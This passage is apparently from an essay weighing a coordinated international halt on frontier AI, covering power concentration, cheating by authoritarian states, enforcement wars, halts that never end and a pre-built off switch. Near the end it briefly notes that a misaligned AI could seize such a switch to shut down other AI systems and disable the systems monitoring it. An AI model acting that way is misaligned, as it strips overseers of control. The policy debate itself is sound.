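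Barnett and Scher rate the risk of bad lock-in under a halt as Mid, no better than their ratings for Light-Touch and Threat of Sabotage, two of the three courses they reject. They argue that careful design and multilateral enforcement can reduce the risk. One government would hold all the power if the United States won a race to superintelligence and then stopped everyone else, but not if many countries had built the off switch together beforehand, under the same rules.

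This is a convincing reason to prefer a shared halt to an imposed one, but it doesn't show that a shared halt is safer than no halt. Barnett and Scher also call centralised control of compute a major risk, and they leave for future research the question of how to centralise control without authoritarianism.

MIRI's draft treaty is less equal than MIRI's description suggests. The American and Chinese vetoes would help stop either government from turning the inspectors against the other. They would not protect smaller countries if the two agreed, or citizens from their own government, which could cite the treaty as a reason to watch its researchers. *The Perpetual Technological Cage* warns that if the United States and China build superintelligence, they will keep every other country from doing so, by force if necessary. That warning is about a race, but a halt could end the same way if those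 two countries decided when development resumed and who took part.

Advocates of a halt can reply that uncontrolled AI development also concentrates power, either in a few companies or in the government that takes them over. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring them to publish what they do, and having their powers expire unless renewed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, responds to the charge that controls on compute amount to dictatorship. He argues that large dangers sometimes justify real downsides, and that critics with less intrusive ideas should propose them.

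A halt might also give countries time to strengthen their checks and balances, but Carlsmith points out that the balance of power could just as easily get worse during it. Technical knowledge about alignment is much less likely to go backwards. MIRI's rating of Mid therefore seems fair if the halt mostly involves counting chips, but optimistic if it involves policing research for decades.

### Ground lost to authoritarian governments

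Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues that a Western ban would move the research elsewhere and give China a monopoly. This is a strong objection to a ban that covers only the West, but MIRI wants China to stop as well. The harder question is whether China would comply. Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for many years despite a treaty banning such weapons, which had no effective way to verify compliance.

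A treaty to halt AI could restrain democracies more than dictatorships, because an authoritarian government would find it easier to keep a project secret, even with inspectors. An American researcher who discovered an illegal project could go to a newspaper or to Congress, while a Chinese researcher would take a much greater risk by speaking out.

Even if everybody obeyed a halt, the countries now ahead might lose their lead, because rivals would have time to catch up and inspectors might learn valuable secrets. Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. Some of them consider permanent dictatorship a minor problem compared with extinction. Others think it hardly matters who builds superintelligence, because nobody will be able to control it.

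MIRI gives the second answer, which is reasonable if alignment is very hard. But if there is a fair chance of solving alignment, it matters a great deal who leads when development restarts. Losing the lead does little harm while the halt holds, so this objection is strongest against a halt that is likely to break down into a race.

### War over enforcement

Suppose the countries enforcing a halt discover a large secret project in a nuclear-armed state, and the state refuses to close it. They can let the project continue, which may end the halt, or attack it, which may start a war. Carlsmith warns that the more a halt relies on force, the higher the risk of war between great powers. Weapons designed with AI could make such a war a threat to humanity's whole future.

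Supporters of a halt answer that racing could also lead to war. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that America's adversaries might take extreme action to prevent it from dominating the world through AI if they believed it could, even if that turned out to be technically impossible. A halt that both sides could verify would remove much of that fear.

The case for a halt can itself encourage the belief that a lead in AI will bring permanent military supremacy. Carlsmith notes that people who discuss alignment often assume this, and he thinks spreading the idea could be harmful even if it is true. A general who accepts that superintelligence would be the ultimate weapon, but not that it would be uncontrollable, has a reason to build it first.

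MIRI rates the risk of war under a halt as Low, which is plausible if the United States and China both want the halt. If one of them had to force it on the other, the risk would look much more like that in the Threat of Sabotage scenario, which MIRI rates High.

### A halt that nobody can end

Barnett and Scher want a halt to last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries". They expect the list of permitted AI activities to grow as understanding improves. But a temporary halt could become permanent without anyone planning it. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 online post, records a conversation with antra, a contributor at Anima Labs who opposes a pause. Antra thinks politics would make a pause virtually impossible to end, and that people would foresee this when deciding whether to cheat.

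A halt could be hard to end. An official who approved a restart would take the blame for any disaster that followed, while hardly anyone would blame an official for a cure that researchers never found. Any safety test would also leave some doubt, so a cautious committee could always ask for another.

Carlsmith believes never developing superintelligence would be a serious mistake. If the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe stays at 0.1%, it adds up to 3% over 30 years, 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. He also doubts a permanent halt is possible, because enforcement will be imperfect. If he is right, governments are more likely to keep a halt going too long and then lose control of it than to maintain it forever.

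A sunset clause would help prevent a permanent halt, but if renewal required both the United States and China to agree, either could end the halt, even after secretly preparing to race. If the halt instead continued until both agreed to lift it, either could prolong it indefinitely. No voting rule fully protects against both dangers, so short renewable terms suit people who mainly fear a permanent halt, and an open-ended halt suits those who mainly fear misaligned AI.

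According to American Affairs, opponents of a pause in AI research, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, think it would obstruct useful progress and set a bad precedent for science, because they consider the fears behind it unproven. If they are right about the danger, a halt would waste years and teach governments that they can stop a science based on speculation. But a halt would also prevent the experience that might show whether they are right.

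Advocates of a halt usually reply that most of AI's benefits don't require the dangerous kind. Keep The Future Human proposes forbidding full AGI and superintelligence while letting people continue to build systems that only answer questions, narrow tools, and general systems no better than humans. Carlsmith suspects that people would have to give up more than such proposals suggest. Under MIRI's draft treaty they would give up even more, since it would ban nearly all new large general-purpose models.

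### A badly designed stop

Politicians might also write bad rules. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra predicts that lobbyists, and industries threatened by AI, would take over the drafting, and that fear of regulation would drive chips onto the black market. The temptation to cheat is larger with AI than with nuclear weapons, because AI can be useful to its owner in complete secrecy, while a nuclear weapon has little everyday use and a government has to reveal it to deter anyone.

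Antra optimistically guesses that there is a 50% chance of good rules after an accident, and thinks bad rules would permanently damage the prospects for alignment. Whether it is sensible to bet on those odds depends on how dangerous the present course is. Suppose good rules would leave a 10% risk of catastrophe and bad rules a 60% risk. At even odds, the average risk is 35%. That is better than the present course if its risk is 50%, but much worse than the present course if its risk is 20%. Antra also sees value in futures where AI flourishes after humans have lost power. Most supporters of a halt would call that a catastrophe, so they should weigh the bet differently.

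Carlsmith fears that a clumsy attempt at restraint could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. Even a halt that worked could cause a backlash. If governments stopped frontier development after a frightening incident and no disaster followed, nobody could easily tell whether the halt had prevented one or the danger had never existed. Voters who had lost jobs or savings would probably believe there had been no danger, and might reject the next warning.

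The post's author, who left the conversation more wary of a pause, answered that governments should work out the rules thoroughly before an accident, because politicians who panic without a plan would be even more likely to damage alignment work. That is a good argument for preparing, whether or not a halt follows.

### Building the switch without deciding to use it

Barnett and Scher offer the off switch as a measure that people could support without agreeing about the risk of extinction. It could have several levels, from briefly stopping one AI project to a worldwide moratorium, and a first version might operate only in the United States. Governments would have to build much of it in advance, since nobody could set up worldwide inspections during an emergency.

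Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes" and finds the case for it quite strong. He argues that opponents who admit survival might require slowing down, but refuse to prepare for it, are in effect planning to die if it does. He also thinks brakes could change what rivals want to do. In his example, a country believes there is a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The country has a reason to race if its rival is racing, but if the rival is waiting, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Two countries with these beliefs would each be glad to wait if inspections let them see that the other was waiting too.

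Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, took a similar position on 4 June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The company said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development, and that it expected to do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up. A credible pause would also need rules about what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes, and Anthropic proposed none.

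News reports made the statement sound stronger than it was. The Straits Times' headline, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), presented the option as a demand. The article also noted that White House officials and others in the industry had accused the company of using safety concerns to slow its rivals. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed days earlier to sell shares to the public, at a valuation near $1 trillion.

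An off switch may be a good idea whatever a company's motives, but those motives are a reason not to let AI companies design it alone. The promise to pause also requires little of Anthropic until its competitors can prove that they have stopped. By November Amodei was calling a pause infeasible and undesirable, which is hard to reconcile with wanting one as an option.

Some critics of AI regulation accept a much more limited off switch, one that would let a company turn off its own systems without giving anyone power over the world's chips. SB 1047, a failed California AI bill, would have required companies to keep such a switch for highly capable models. After the Hugging Face break-in, Ball said he did not believe he had ever criticised that part of the bill.

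#### Whether the switch is safer than the halt

An off switch that is never used still carries the danger of concentrated power, though it avoids the harms of stopping, such as delayed medicine, a lost lead or a ban that nobody dares to lift. The register of chips, the inspectors and the legal authority to close a data centre would exist from the start, and whoever controlled them could use them for other purposes. The controllers' power would grow as more of the economy came to depend on AI that they could turn off.

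Barnett and Scher recognise several of these dangers, including illegitimate power grabs, hacking and a misaligned AI using the switch to shut down other AI systems. Such an AI could disable the systems that monitor it.

The people in charge could also act too soon. Barnett and Scher accept that false alarms could be costly, and they leave open how many to tolerate. Suppose, for illustration, that one authority can order a shutdown and wrongly sees an emergency in 5% of ordinary years. Over ten such years, the chance of at least one needless shutdown is about 40%. If two authorities had to agree, and made their mistakes independently, the chance would fall to about 2.5%. But if each recognises 95% of real emergencies, both would recognise only about 90% of them. Two authorities would also take longer to act, and would probably make some of the same mistakes because they would see the same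 evidence.

A better compromise would be to vary the rules with a halt's length and scope. One authority could order a stop at a single data centre, which would lapse after a few days, while a longer or wider halt would need the consent of several countries. Mistakes would then do less harm, and someone who seized one office could not shut down the world's AI.

Having an off switch for AI development makes a halt more likely, for bad reasons as well as good ones. It could also make companies less careful if they assumed somebody else would stop them in time. But without a switch, a frightened government might have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a data centre, so having one could make the response to a real emergency less violent.

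Governments might also fail to use it when they should. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks supervised development under Plan A could produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut everything down. But in comments that Zvi quotes, Soares thinks people are more likely to push ahead than to listen.

No one can keep the option of a halt open forever, either. Better methods keep reducing the number of chips that a dangerous project needs, and Barnett and Scher ask how far powerful AI could spread before an off switch became unworkable. If governments build the switch but put off the decision for long enough, they will lose the ability to halt AI without choosing to give it up.
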